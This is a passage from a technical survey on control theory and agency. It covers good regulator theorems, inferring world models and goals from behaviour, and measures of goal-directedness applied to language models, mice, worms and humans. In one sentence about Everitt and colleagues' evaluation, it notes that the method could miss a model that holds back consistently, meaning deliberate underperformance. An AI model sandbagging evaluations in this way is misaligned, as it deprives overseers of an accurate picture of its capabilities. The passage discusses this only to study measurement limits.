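In 2026 the research group Dovetail extended the theorem from reducing entropy to approaching a goal. The goal is a probability distribution over outcomes, and the controller's loss is the KL divergence of the goal from the distribution of outcomes the controller produces, averaged over the starting states. If the goal is to succeed every time, the loss in each starting state is −log₂ of the chance of success from that state.

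Suppose it rains half the time, and an agent can go out with an umbrella, go out without one, or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with the right equipment for the weather. An agent that can't see the weather does best by tossing a coin to decide whether to take the umbrella, for a loss of 1 bit. An agent that chooses correctly 99% of the time has a loss of 0.01 bits.

The original theorem gives no information about this second agent. A blind agent that stays at home always fails, so its outcome has no entropy and it removes the full bit of uncertainty about the weather. B is therefore 1 bit, while the successful agent removes only 0.92 bits.

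The extension instead compares the agent with a blind one that faces the same weather and has the same goal. The agent's information about the state is at least the difference between their losses, minus a correction that is zero for an agent that never fails. For a goal of certain success, we can prove the case without the correction in three steps:

1. Make a "blurred" copy of the agent, which takes the same actions equally often overall but without looking at the state.
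2. In any given state, every action that the original agent might take succeeds. The copy's loss there is therefore at most −log₂ of its chance of taking one of those actions. This is no more than the KL divergence between the original agent's choices in that state and the copy's choices, because ignoring detail never increases a divergence.
3. Averaged over the states, these divergences equal the mutual information between state and action. The copy's loss is therefore no more than the original agent's information, and neither is the loss of the best blind agent.

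An agent that always dresses for the weather therefore needs at least 1 bit.

The correction is necessary because the agent that is right 99% of the time lowered the loss by 0.99 bits with only 0.92 bits of information. The mismatch is much larger for the walker with the unreliable sensor, which lowered the loss by 0.58 bits with only 0.19 bits of information. The extension is therefore most useful for agents that rarely fail.

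The same work includes an informal experiment that tests for knowledge of the dynamics. Suppose an agent reliably solves Rubik's cubes, and we stop it from turning one face clockwise. Three anticlockwise turns have the same effect as one clockwise turn, so an agent that understood the cube would still solve it, but in more moves. If the agent gets stuck, it knew less about how the cube works than its success suggested. Measuring the agent's information about the state could not have revealed this, because the agent can see the whole cube in both cases.

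### Regulators as models

People often cite a theorem from Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", as proof that a successful controller needs a model. In the theorem's set-up, as *a generalization of the good regulator theorem* describes it, a regulator sees the state of a system and responds with an action. The state and action together determine an output, and the regulator aims to minimize the output's entropy.

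Suppose the regulator sometimes produces one output and sometimes another in the same state. It could lower the entropy by always producing whichever of the two is more common overall. The best regulator therefore produces a single output in each state. If several actions lead to that output, the regulator can drop all but one. This leaves a rule that gives one action for each state, which Conant and Ashby call a model.

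This is a very weak sense of "model". In the umbrella example, a regulator that always stays at home counts as a model of the weather even though it ignores the weather, because its output has no entropy and its rule gives one action for each state. Conant and Ashby also assume that the regulator sees the full state, so it doesn't have to infer it. *A generalization of the good regulator theorem* removes this assumption by proving a version for regulators with imperfect knowledge.

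Wentworth proposed a stronger fix in 2021. The regulator receives data about the system and has to store what it needs from them before it learns which of several tasks it faces. If the tasks are varied enough, a regulator that performs all of them optimally and stores nothing unnecessary must store exactly the probability of each state given the data.

How much a controller must know depends on the variety of tasks it might face. Suppose an upward gust is 60% likely after one reading and 90% likely after another. A walker whose only task is to reach +1 should take the same steps in both cases, so it can store both readings as "probably up". But if it might later be offered a bet on the gust at odds of four to one, it needs to distinguish the two readings. With enough possible bets, it needs the exact probability.

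Control theory has its own result of this kind, the internal model principle, which Francis and Wonham proved for linear systems in 1976. Suppose the wind pushes an object by the same unknown amount d at every step, and a controller tries to hold the object at 0. If the controller pushes back by half the displacement, the object settles at 2d, where the two pushes balance. Suppose the controller also has a memory that stores the sum of all displacements so far, and it pushes back by an additional quarter of this total. The object can then come to rest only if the total stops changing, so the displacement must be 0 and the push from the memory must exactly cancel the wind.

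The memory would keep its value indefinitely if the displacement stayed at 0, just as the wind keeps its strength. In this sense the memory is a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. To cancel a disturbance that rises and falls regularly, the controller would need an oscillator with the same period. According to the principle, a linear feedback controller must contain such a copy if it removes the error completely and still does so after small changes in the system. If it didn't have to tolerate such changes, we could build the right push for one particular wind into the controller, and it would need no memory. A controller that may leave a small error needs no copy either. The copy covers only the disturbance, so the principle doesn't imply that the controller contains a model of its whole environment.

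In 2025, Baltieri, Biehl, Capucci and Virgo connected this kind of model to Bayesian reasoning. They showed that we can interpret a controller's internal model as a record of which states of the outside world are possible, but not how probable each one is. The controller updates this record as new signals arrive.

In a second paper that year, the same four researchers proved that an observer can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently. The observer can treat the agent's belief in each internal state as a list of the outside states from which the agent will go on to succeed. If the actual outside state is on the list now, the next outside state will be on the list for the agent's next internal state, because otherwise the agent would later fail. A true belief therefore stays true when the agent updates it.

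But the beliefs may be trivial. An agent with a single internal state always believes the same thing, that the world is in a condition it can handle. The four researchers accept this and regard the model as something an observer attributes to the system. Their result applies far more widely than Conant and Ashby's, but that breadth means it can't distinguish agents that plan from devices that work without planning.

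### Agents that can pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* gets a much more detailed model out of an agent by assuming, as Wentworth's repair does, that the agent can handle many goals. The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent sees the current one.
- Every state is reachable from every other, there are at least two actions, and the transition probabilities don't change over time.
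- The agent takes a goal as input and doesn't randomize.
- For every goal built from sequences of at most n subgoals, the agent's chance of success is at least 1−δ times the best possible chance.

We can then estimate any transition probability P by giving the agent goals and watching what it does. The error is at most

√( 2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)) ).

Suppose a walker's attempts to step up succeed with a probability that we don't know, but that the walker acts as if it knows. We can estimate this probability from the walker's choices without watching its attempts. We let it choose between two goals with its first action, after which it must make 100 attempts. Action a commits it to at most k successes, and action b commits it to more than k. A perfect walker picks the more likely goal. We repeat the offer with different values of k, and if the walker switches from b to a at around k = 70, the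 probability is about 0.7.

When the probability is 0.7 and a perfect agent pursues goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.065. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate on goals of up to 10,001 subgoals still reveals the probability to within 0.02. In experiments, the same approach recovered accurate models from agents that strongly violated the assumption about success rates.

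The limit is much less informative for rare events. If a transition has a probability of 0.001, the possible error with 101 subgoals is 0.0045, which is larger than the probability itself. An agent can therefore be good at all these goals without having learned that a rare accident is possible.

The theorem also doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate results. To maximize its chance of reaching a state on the next step, an agent only needs to know which action is most likely to lead there. It makes the same choice whether that action succeeds 70% of the time or 90%. *General agents contain world models* proves that even an optimal agent of this kind gives no useful bound on any transition probability.

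A critic could reply that the result comes mostly from the choice of goals. Few people want exactly 70 of 100 attempts to succeed, and an agent that can choose correctly between such goals has in effect answered a question about a probability. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) calls this class of goals unnatural for a similar reason. The theorem also shows only that we can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices. The agent may have no separate model that it consults when it plans.

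A further question is whether an agent could avoid learning a model by acting at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, proves that it can't, as long as its failure rate δ is below 1/2. For goals of up to 2n+1 subgoals, the error is at most

√( 2P(1−P)L / n ) + 2L/(3n) + 1/n, where L = ln[ 2(1−δ) / (1−2δ) ].

With n = 100 and a failure rate δ of 10%, we can estimate a probability of 0.7 to within about 0.07. The estimate gets worse as δ approaches the cut-off of 1/2. An agent that tosses a coin to choose between the two goals on offer, and then pursues the chosen one as well as possible, succeeds half the time. That is always at least half the best possible rate, so the agent satisfies δ = 1/2 even though its choice reveals nothing about the environment.

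Cifuentes also extends the theorem to environments the agent sees only in part, and reduces the number of goals the agent has to master. In the original theorem, that number grows doubly exponentially with n. Goals that combine only two sequences of subgoals are enough, and the number of such goals grows only exponentially. The error for these goals shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than in the original theorem.

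Harwood and colleagues drop the requirement of many goals. They consider an environment with n states and m actions, and treat all transition probabilities as equally likely beforehand. Someone who learns which policy is optimal for a given reward function gains exactly n log₂ m bits of information about the environment. The result requires only that some states earn more reward than others and that the policy is deterministic and has no memory.

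The proof relies on swapping actions. If one policy is optimal in an environment, we can make any other policy optimal by swapping the effects of the two policies' actions wherever they differ. Every policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, and ties are so rare that we can ignore them. There are mⁿ policies, so learning which one is optimal leaves only 1/mⁿ of the possible environments.

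With ten states and four actions, this comes to 20 bits, while a full description of the environment takes 360 separate probabilities. Writing down the policy also takes exactly 20 bits, 2 for each state. The policy records which action is best in each state, but nothing about what the other actions would do. An agent that happened to pick the right policy at random would have the same 20 bits, so the result doesn't show that the agent learned anything.

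All these ways of inferring a model from a policy require us to know the agent's goal. Suppose a walker presses the same button three times. If the button moves it right, it may be trying to reach +3, and if the button moves it left, it may be trying to reach −3. Knowing the goal would tell us which way the button moves it.

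## Inferring a cost function from behaviour and scoring the fit

If we know which way the button moves the walker, we can infer something about the goal from three presses. Inverse optimal control looks for a cost function that would make behaviour like this optimal. Inverse reinforcement learning is the same problem stated with rewards. Bellman and Kalaba (1963) posed the problem and solved some simple cases in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*.

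A year later Rudolf Kalman asked when a linear controller is optimal for some quadratic cost. He hoped that working backwards from controller to cost would reveal "general properties shared by all optimal control laws". The question also mattered in practice. *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems* (Obermayer and Muckler, 1965) describes engineers who tried one cost function after another until the resulting controller looked good, so they were really relying on their own judgement.

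### A test that a controller can fail

Take a system whose state x changes at the rate x + u, where u is the control. Left alone, it runs away from 0 exponentially. A controller that applies u = −kx changes the rate to (1−k)x, so any gain k above 1 brings the state back. Suppose the cost qx² + u² adds up over time, with q positive. The cost-to-go again has the form Px², and in continuous time the Bellman equation gives

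q + 2P − P² = 0, with best gain k = P.

We can solve for q to get q = k² − 2k. A gain of 3 is optimal for q = 3. A gain of 1.5 would need q = −0.75, which would reward states away from 0. That controller stabilizes the system, but no cost of the assumed form makes it optimal.

Kalman's general condition covers systems with many state variables and one control. Imagine cutting the feedback loop where the control enters the system and feeding in an oscillation of frequency ω. It passes through the system and the controller and comes back multiplied by −L(iω), where L(iω) is a complex number that records the change in size and timing. The difference between what went in and what came back is 1 + L(iω) times the original, so engineers call this factor the return difference. A stabilizing controller is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when

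|1 + L(iω)| ≥ 1 at every frequency.

In the example, L(iω) = k/(iω − 1), and the squared return difference is (ω² + (k−1)²)/(ω² + 1). For a stabilizing gain, this is at least 1 only if k is at least 2, which agrees with the direct calculation except in the borderline case k = 2. Obermayer and Muckler describe the condition in words, saying that a controller is optimal if and only if feedback reduces the effect of variations in the components.

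The condition also guarantees that the loop tolerates some error in gain and timing. The loop is on the edge of instability when L equals −1 at some frequency, and Kalman's condition keeps L at least a distance of 1 from that point. If L is a negative real number, it must therefore be −2 or less, so we can multiply the gain by anything above 1/2 without L reaching −1. This limit is tight, because halving the gain of the controller with gain 2 puts the loop on the edge of instability. At a frequency where L has size 1, the points 0, −1 and L form a triangle with two sides of length 1 and a third at least as long, so the angle at 0 is at least 60 degrees. The signal could therefore arrive up to a sixth of a cycle late before the loop became unstable.

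An observer can test for this kind of optimality without knowing the cost function. If weakening the motor by 40% makes the system unstable, the controller was not optimal for any cost function in Kalman's class.

The test depends heavily on which costs we allow. Kreindler and Jameson (1972) showed that every linear controller without internal memory is optimal if the cost may include a product of state and control. In the example, the cost (u + 1.5x)² is never negative and is always zero for a controller that applies u = −1.5x, because it penalizes only departures from that rule. Obermayer and Muckler had already warned that a suitable cost can make even an unstable system "optimum", and kept to Kalman's restrictions for that reason.

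### When the controller has to estimate the state

Kalman also assumed that the controller measures every state variable directly. By the separation principle, the optimal controller with a noisy sensor applies the same gain to a Kalman filter's estimate of the state. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that such controllers have no guaranteed margins, so they may tolerate less error than a controller that measures the state directly.

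Doyle's counterexample has two state variables and a sensor that reads one of them. When the cost weights and the noise intensities all equal 1, the system becomes unstable if the motor is 6% stronger or 8% weaker than expected. If both variables were measured exactly, the same gain would keep the system stable however much stronger the motor was, or if it was weaker by just over half. The 6% and 8% margins shrink as the cost of displacement and the noise in the motion grow. If both are 10,000, a motor that is 0.01% too strong would destabilize the system.

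The filter is the weak point because it predicts the effect of each action from the motor's nominal strength. The separation principle relies on each action moving the state and the estimate by the same amount. When the motor is stronger than its nominal value, each action moves the state further than the estimate, and the controller then reacts to an error that its own actions created.

A narrow margin is evidence against optimality only if we know that the controller measures the whole state, because an optimal controller with poor sensors can also be fragile.

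Obermayer and Muckler hoped to use Kalman's method to find out what people minimize when they steer a vehicle or keep a marker on a moving target. Earlier researchers had started from a guessed cost function. Roig (1962) found that a person performed about as well as a heavily constrained controller that minimized squared error, although the two moved differently from moment to moment. Leonard (1960) varied the settings in models of trained operators and found that people usually came close to the lowest squared error their limitations allowed. An exception was the F-80 jet, whose ailerons the subjects controlled loosely while concentrating on pitch. They may well have been minimizing something sensible other than squared aileron error. Obermayer and Muckler's calculations were inconclusive, partly because some existing models of operators didn't fit the theory's assumptions.

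### Too many goals fit

Without Kalman's restrictions, optimality can't be used as a test, because every policy is optimal for some reward. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell showed in 2000 that a policy is optimal for exactly the rewards that satisfy a set of linear inequalities, which require each chosen action to be at least as good as every alternative. A reward of zero everywhere satisfies them for any policy. Ng and Russell therefore had to add criteria for choosing among the solutions, such as favouring rewards that make the alternatives much worse.

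If a walker steps right in every situation and only its endpoint matters, the inequalities require each endpoint to be at least as good as the one to its left. They don't determine how much better +3 is than +1, so we can't use them to predict whether the walker would choose a gamble between +3 and −1 over a certain +1.

An agent's actions don't reveal whether its reward depends on the endpoint or on each step. Suppose two walkers start at 0. One receives its final position as a reward, and the other receives 1 for each step right and −1 for each step left. Every path earns both walkers the same total, so they behave alike. More generally, we can add to each step's reward the change in any quantity that depends on the state. Over a whole path, these changes add up to the quantity's final value minus its initial value. If the quantity has the same value at every endpoint, the addition changes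 every policy's total from a given start by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

An experimenter who can alter the environment may be able to separate such goals. For example, the experimenter could put the walker on a belt that carries it three places left whenever it steps right. A walker that cares about its final position would then step left, while one that values the steps themselves would keep stepping right. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) say in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that such experiments can in principle identify a goal if the agent sees everything, maximizes utility perfectly and generalizes perfectly to each new environment. They think these assumptions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

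People don't meet these conditions either, and allowing for mistakes makes the reward even harder to infer. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann modelled behaviour as the product of a reward and a planner, the process that turns the reward into actions. The walker that always steps right might want to reach +3 and plan well. It might want to reach −3 and choose the worst action every time. Or it might want nothing and have a planner that steps right regardless. All three accounts predict every step correctly. Preferring the simplest one doesn't help much, because the first and second differ only by two reversed signs, and the third is about as short as the policy itself.

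Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that we need assumptions about how people make mistakes before we can infer what they want. This seems right, and it fits Kalman's result, which is informative because he assumed a perfect planner and a narrow class of costs.

### Scoring a goal by its predictions

Alignment researchers have mostly responded by measuring how much assuming a goal helps to predict a system's behaviour, rather than looking for the one true goal. This follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when this helps us predict what it does.

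MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this into a formula. To predict the behaviour of an agent with utility function U, they use the soft-optimal policies π_β for U, which range from random at β = 0 to nearly perfect at high β. Each of these policies is the most random one that achieves its level of expected utility, so it assumes nothing about the agent beyond the goal and its competence. Maximum-entropy goal-directedness (MEG) is then

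MEG(π) = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(aₜ|xₜ) − log(1/m) ) ],

where aₜ is the action taken in state xₜ, m is the number of available actions, and E averages over what happens under the agent's actual policy π. The score is the number of bits by which the best goal-based prediction beats a uniform guess.

In their example, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves toward it 80% of the time. The best prediction gives a probability of 0.8 to the direction of the cheese and scores 0.28 bits. If the mouse always moved toward the cheese, the best prediction would score 1 bit.

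Rearranging the formula connects it to KL control:

MEG(π) = D(π‖uniform) − min over β of D(π‖π_β).

The first term is the control cost of the behaviour when the default is to choose every action at random. The second is the part of that cost that the goal does not explain. The table shows this for several walkers and two possible goals: ending as far right as possible, with position as utility, and ending at +1 or more.

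| Walker | Bits for "as far right as possible" | Bits for "+1 or more" |
|---|---|---|
| Always steps right | 3 | 1 |
| Steps right with probability 3/4 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Guarantees +1 or more at the lowest control cost | 0.57 | 1 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always steps left | 3 | 1 |

When the goal is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues take the highest score over a class of utility functions. The first and third walkers both end at +1 or more every time, but the first scores highest on a more demanding goal. The third walker's score for "+1 or more" equals that goal's optimization power of 1 bit, because the walker uses no more control than the goal requires.

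MEG doesn't change if we rescale the utilities, and it is zero for a goal that the agent can't affect, such as reaching +10 in three steps. It gives the same score to a walker that does its best and one that does its worst, as the last row shows, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that the score of the walker that does its worst could be given a minus sign. That would separate success from failure at a known goal, but it wouldn't resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, since we would still have to decide whether a walker that always steps left wants to reach −3 or is very bad at reaching +3.

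They also prove that if an agent's actions affect a distant outcome only through the state of the world tomorrow, its highest score for intermediate goals about tomorrow is at least as high as its highest score for goals about the distant outcome. So an observer who suspects a long-term plan doesn't have to wait for it to finish to find evidence that the system is pursuing something.

Their experiments used CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to walk from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top row. Wind pushes it an extra square upwards 30% of the time. In one experiment they widened the goal from one square to four and computed the best policy each time. For the true reward, MEG was 37.8 natural units (1.44 bits each) with one goal square, 21.4 with two, 16.8 with three and 18.9 with four. When they used a neural network to find the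 utility function that best explained the behaviour, the score stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal explained its path better than the reward it had maximized.

The search reached 34.3 for the one-square goal, less than the 37.8 for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues explain that the search can get stuck, so in general it gives only a lower bound.

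In the other experiment, the agent replaced some of its best moves with random ones. The score for the true reward was only 2.4 when it moved randomly a tenth of the time, and 0.2 when it did so half the time. The first score is surprisingly low for an agent that picks the best move more than nine times in ten. This is probably because its mistakes don't fit the soft-optimal model. A soft-optimal agent rarely makes a disastrous move, but this agent's random moves were as likely to take it toward the cliff as on a harmless detour. Where the goal was unknown, the network found utility functions that raised the score to 26.1. A low MEG can therefore mean either that a system has no goal or that it has one but makes mistakes that don't fit the model.

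The score also depends on which variables we include in the utility function. If the utility function can reward specific actions, every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for the goal of acting exactly as it does. This is Kreindler and Jameson's problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid it by leaving actions out of the utility function, and they advise against scoring a language model on goals about its own text. They add that a low score may only mean we left out the variable the system is optimizing.

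*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* takes this point further. A tennis player might want to win, or to win by a certain margin, and a mouse might want this piece of cheese or any cheese. If the mouse has only ever met one piece, both goals predict the same behaviour and get the same score. We could test this by offering it a different piece, but some finer distinction would always remain untested. The paper also considers two mice racing for the same cheese. Each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, so a model of a single agent in an indifferent environment no longer applies, and the calculations for several agents quickly become too large. The paper concludes that any such score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues would probably accept most of this, since Dennett's view already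 ties goals to their usefulness for prediction. But the fit is still informative, because the coin-flipping walker scores zero for every goal in the table, whoever does the calculation.

### A goal or a simpler rule

MEG compares a goal's predictions only with those of random behaviour. If we treat the ratchet's three steps as choices between right and left, the ratchet scores 3 bits, the same as a walker that chose its steps. But the rule "every step goes right" predicts the ratchet's steps just as well as the goal does.

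*Agents and Devices* (2018), by Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg, tests the agent hypothesis against a fairer alternative. As MacDermott and colleagues summarize it, the method uses Bayes' theorem to compute the probability that a system is an agent rather than "just a device", meaning a rule that maps inputs to outputs without any goal. The agent hypothesis consists of a utility function, with simpler functions given higher prior probability, and a planner that acts at random a fixed fraction of the time.

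Suppose a walker takes 20 steps and keeps heading for the same endpoint, even though random gusts sometimes throw it off course. It can be in 210 different situations. Describing it as a device that lists a step for each situation takes up to 210 bits, while naming one of the 21 endpoints as its goal takes 4.4. The goal description is much shorter, even after adding some bits for the planner. This isn't true for the ratchet, because a very short rule covers all 210 situations. But a short rule such as "step toward +4" would also describe the first walker well, so whether we call that walker a device or an agent depends on how many bits we count for the planner.

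Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, has proposed a measure based on the length of programs. In simplified form, a policy scores at least g bits if, for some goal, every policy that does equally well takes at least g more bits to describe than the goal does. The ratchet scores close to zero because its policy is so short. The definition has to limit computing time. Otherwise, a short program that takes any goal and tries every possible plan would count as a policy, and no policy in a small world could score more than roughly the length of that program. Finding the shortest program is impossible in general, so the measure is more useful for theory than for experiments.

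Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, describe their proposal as close to simplified versions of these two. It develops the coherence score that compares policies drawn from random rewards with random policies. They add a comparison between policies for sparse rewards, where only some states or transitions give any reward, and policies for dense rewards. An agent with sparse rewards has to look further ahead, so Xu and Rivera regard a policy as more goal-directed if it is more likely to have come from sparse rewards.

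To apply this to a language model, they fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems in two ways, with a training signal from either one random token in each text or all of them. They then trained a classifier to tell the resulting models apart by their internal activity. On models fine-tuned with a second set of problems, the classifier ranked those trained on one token as sparsest, followed by those trained on ten and then those trained on all tokens. The classifier had learned something about how the models were trained. But a model trained on one token is still only learning to predict text, and the experiment does not show that it plans further ahead or pursues a goal.

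### Language models given a goal

When a prompt states the goal, we can ask how fully the model pursues it. In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) take the gap in performance between random actions and an optimal agent with the same capabilities as the model, and define goal-directedness as the share of that gap the model closes.

The difficulty is finding out what the model is capable of. In one task, the model has to stack the two tallest blocks, using measurements that are off by about 10% but can be repeated any number of times. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that makes errors of the same size and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, so with three blocks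 a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair averages 16.25 cm. If the simulated builder's towers average 16 cm and the model's average 15.5 cm, the model's goal-directedness is 1/2.

Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full abilities, and most of the others fell clearly short. Models often took too few measurements when measuring was only the first part of a larger task. Encouraging prompts helped only somewhat.

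The score distinguishes skill from effort only if the model tries its best on the separate subtasks. A model that measures carelessly in the subtasks too will look less capable, which makes the simulated builder worse and raises the model's score. The method could therefore miss a model that holds back consistently.

Arghal and colleagues had the open model GPT-OSS-20B find its way through grid mazes and compared its moves with the best ones. It did worse in larger and denser mazes, but rotating or reflecting a maze made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key.

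A soft-optimal model of mistakes would treat those moves as random errors, although they have an obvious pattern. The maze-solving model may have learned to collect keys for their own sake, or it may have wrongly treated a key as necessary. Its success rate doesn't show which. In another maze, two routes to the goal were equally short and a key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs, so it showed a preference for keys even where taking one added no distance.

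Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, tried to separate beliefs from values directly. They recorded one language model making 3,194 moves in a maze with a key and a door, and trained probes to read its apparent position and progress from its internal activity. They then used inverse reinforcement learning to find the values for the maze's states that best explained its moves. These values predicted 29% of unseen moves when the model had to answer at once and 45% after it had reasoned, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four possible moves.

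To see where the rest went wrong, they estimated how much value each move lost and split the loss into two parts. The first is the gap in value between the chosen move and the best move given the model's apparent beliefs. The second is the value the model would gain from knowing its exact state. With reasoning, the first part fell from 0.47 to 0.27 because the moves fit the apparent beliefs better, but the second rose from 0.21 to 0.31 because those beliefs became vaguer.

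The probes identified the model's exact square 35% of the time before reasoning and 13% afterwards. This drop doesn't prove that the model lost track of where it was, because the information may have moved to a form that the probes couldn't decode. Three failures that Okcu and colleagues describe are harder to explain this way, because the model correctly reported that a wall blocked a direction and then chose that direction.

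### What worms steer by

Biologists can't give an animal a goal in a prompt, so they have to infer its goal from its behaviour. In *Identification of animal behavioral strategies by inverse reinforcement learning* (2018), Yamaguchi, Naoki and colleagues did this for the roundworm *C. elegans* using the mathematics of KL control.

The special control cost removes much of the ambiguity about values. If v(x′) is the value of the next state in bits, the best KL controller satisfies

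log₂[ π(x′|x)/p(x′|x) ] = v(x′) + a constant that depends on x.

We can calculate differences in value from the observed behaviour π only if we know the default p. A walker that steps right with probability 4/5 is four times as likely to go right as left, which implies a difference in value of 2 bits between squares two places apart, or 1 bit per place. The same v must also fit the moves from every other state that leads to x′, so the data can contradict the model.

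Yamaguchi and colleagues raised worms at 20°C with plenty of food, then put 80 to 150 of them at a time on a plate that was warmer at one end. They used gradients of 14–20, 17–23 and 20–26°C and tracked the worms for an hour. As the default, they assumed that a worm keeps moving in roughly its current direction. A worm doesn't know its position on the plate, so they described its state by the temperature and how fast it was changing.

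The recovered values were highest at a steady 20°C. The worms favoured rising temperatures in colder places and falling temperatures in warmer ones, which would bring them efficiently to the temperature they were raised at. A second strategy was to move along a line of constant temperature. Values based on both temperature and its rate of change predicted new movements significantly better than values based on temperature alone (p = 0.0002). Simulated worms that followed the recovered values gathered around 20°C, as the real ones had.

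Starved worms avoided the temperature they were raised at, and used only the temperature itself, not its rate of change. The researchers also studied worms with impaired temperature-sensing neurons and found that the AFD neurons were essential for heading toward the preferred temperature.

These results are good evidence about which information the worms use, but weaker evidence that a worm has a goal. Yamaguchi and colleagues tested the strategies against worms that wander at random, but a reflex that turns the worm whenever the temperature moves away from 20°C might predict the data equally well. Their method describes the worms' long runs and gentle curves but not their sharp turns, which provide far fewer data points.

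### Which errors people correct

Emanuel Todorov and Michael Jordan's work on human movement, published in 2002, tests optimal control by looking at the mistakes people leave alone. Suppose you hold a tray in two hands and only its average height matters. Let x₁ and x₂ be how far each hand is above its usual place. The task error is e = x₁ + x₂, and each hand can make one correction. If the cost is the squared remaining error plus the squared size of both corrections, we minimize

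(e + u₁ + u₂)² + u₁² + u₂².

The best correction is u₁ = u₂ = −e/3. If one hand is 3 cm too high and the other is in place, both move down by 1 cm. If one hand is 3 cm too high and the other 3 cm too low, the error e is 0 and neither moves, because correcting them would take effort without reducing the error.

A controller that follows a planned path would bring each hand back to its usual place in both cases. The two theories can predict the same average movement, because on average both hands are in place, but they predict different patterns of variation. If people correct only the errors that affect the task, random variation should build up in the directions that don't affect it and stay small in the directions that do.

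Todorov and Jordan found this pattern in several tasks. In one, people moved a hand through a series of targets, and their paths varied more between the targets than at them. People following a fixed path would have had no reason to follow it more closely at the targets. Adding more targets along the average path made the movements between the original targets less variable, although the intended path was nearly the same.

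An observer can infer the cost function from how a person responds to pushes. If the observer pushes one hand and the other responds, the cost depends on both. The cost does not depend on the difference between the hands if pushing them in opposite directions produces no correction. From these responses the observer can learn which combinations of errors the person cares about, which can't be learned from the average undisturbed movement.

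## Stability and optimization without an explicit goal

Disturbing a system can also show whether it is optimizing at all, without any assumption about its cost function. *The ground of optimization* uses this idea to define an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad set of starting configurations, its basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if it is disturbed on the way.

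Flint's first example is a program that computes the square root of 2. It keeps an estimate x and repeatedly moves it a little way downhill on the function (x²−2)², which is lowest at √2. You can overwrite the estimate while the program runs and the next steps will bring it back, whereas most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if you overwrote a variable. The program's basin is smaller than Flint describes. Flint says the starting estimate can be any number, but from −1 the program goes to −√2, where the function is just as low. At 0 the slope is zero and the program stops immediately. From 30, each step overshoots by more than the last and the estimate grows without limit.

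Builders, their materials and their blueprint also form an optimizing system, because the builders will replace a wall that someone removes overnight. A satellite in orbit is not an optimizing system, because a push puts it into a different orbit.

Yudkowsky's measure depends on how improbable a result is, while Flint's definition depends on what would have happened from other starting points, so the two can give different results. The ratchet and the walker that chooses its steps both score 3 bits for reaching +3 from 0. But when they start at 0, 2, 4 or 6 and take three steps, a walker that aims for +3 and can see its position always gets there, while the ratchet ends at 3, 5, 7 or 9. Conversely, a ball that rolls to a valley floor scores 0 bits if rolling downhill is its default, but the ball and valley are still an optimizing system under Flint's definition.

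Flint compares optimizing systems on three scales. Robustness is how many ways, and how far, we can disturb the system without changing where it ends up. Duality is how clearly we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. Retargetability is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target that it reaches equally well.

| System | Robustness | Duality | Retargetability |
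|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Recovers from changes to its position or speed | No separate part steers the ball | Needs a differently shaped valley |
| Ball, valley and robot | Also gets past barriers, but fails if someone damages the robot's code | The robot steers the ball | Needs a few changes to the robot's memory |
| Tree | Regrows branches and even its trunk | No separate part directs the growth | Needs new DNA in all its cells |

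In a review of the essay, Kosoy pointed out that the condition about disturbances is redundant, because a disturbance that leaves the system inside its basin only gives it another starting point. Without that condition, the definition is that of an attractor, a standard concept in dynamical systems theory, as Flint acknowledges. Control theorists have a standard way of proving that a system has an attractor.

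### From a cost to a basin

A Lyapunov function assigns a number to every state. *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions* (Long, Cortés and Atanasov, 2025) defines it as a continuous function that is zero at the target, is positive everywhere else, and decreases at every step until the system reaches the target. If such a function exists, a system that starts close enough to the target stays close and eventually settles there. We can prove this without calculating the system's path.

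Optimal control often supplies such a function. Suppose the running cost ℓ is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the task has no time limit. If the best action u leads from x to x′, the Bellman equation gives

V(x′) = V(x) − ℓ(x,u).

The cost-to-go V therefore falls at every step by exactly the cost of that step. For example, if the regulator has every coefficient equal to 1 and no noise, its cost-to-go at x = 1 is 1.62. The next step has a cost of 1 for the displacement and 0.38 for the effort, and it moves the state to x = 0.38, where the cost-to-go is 0.24.

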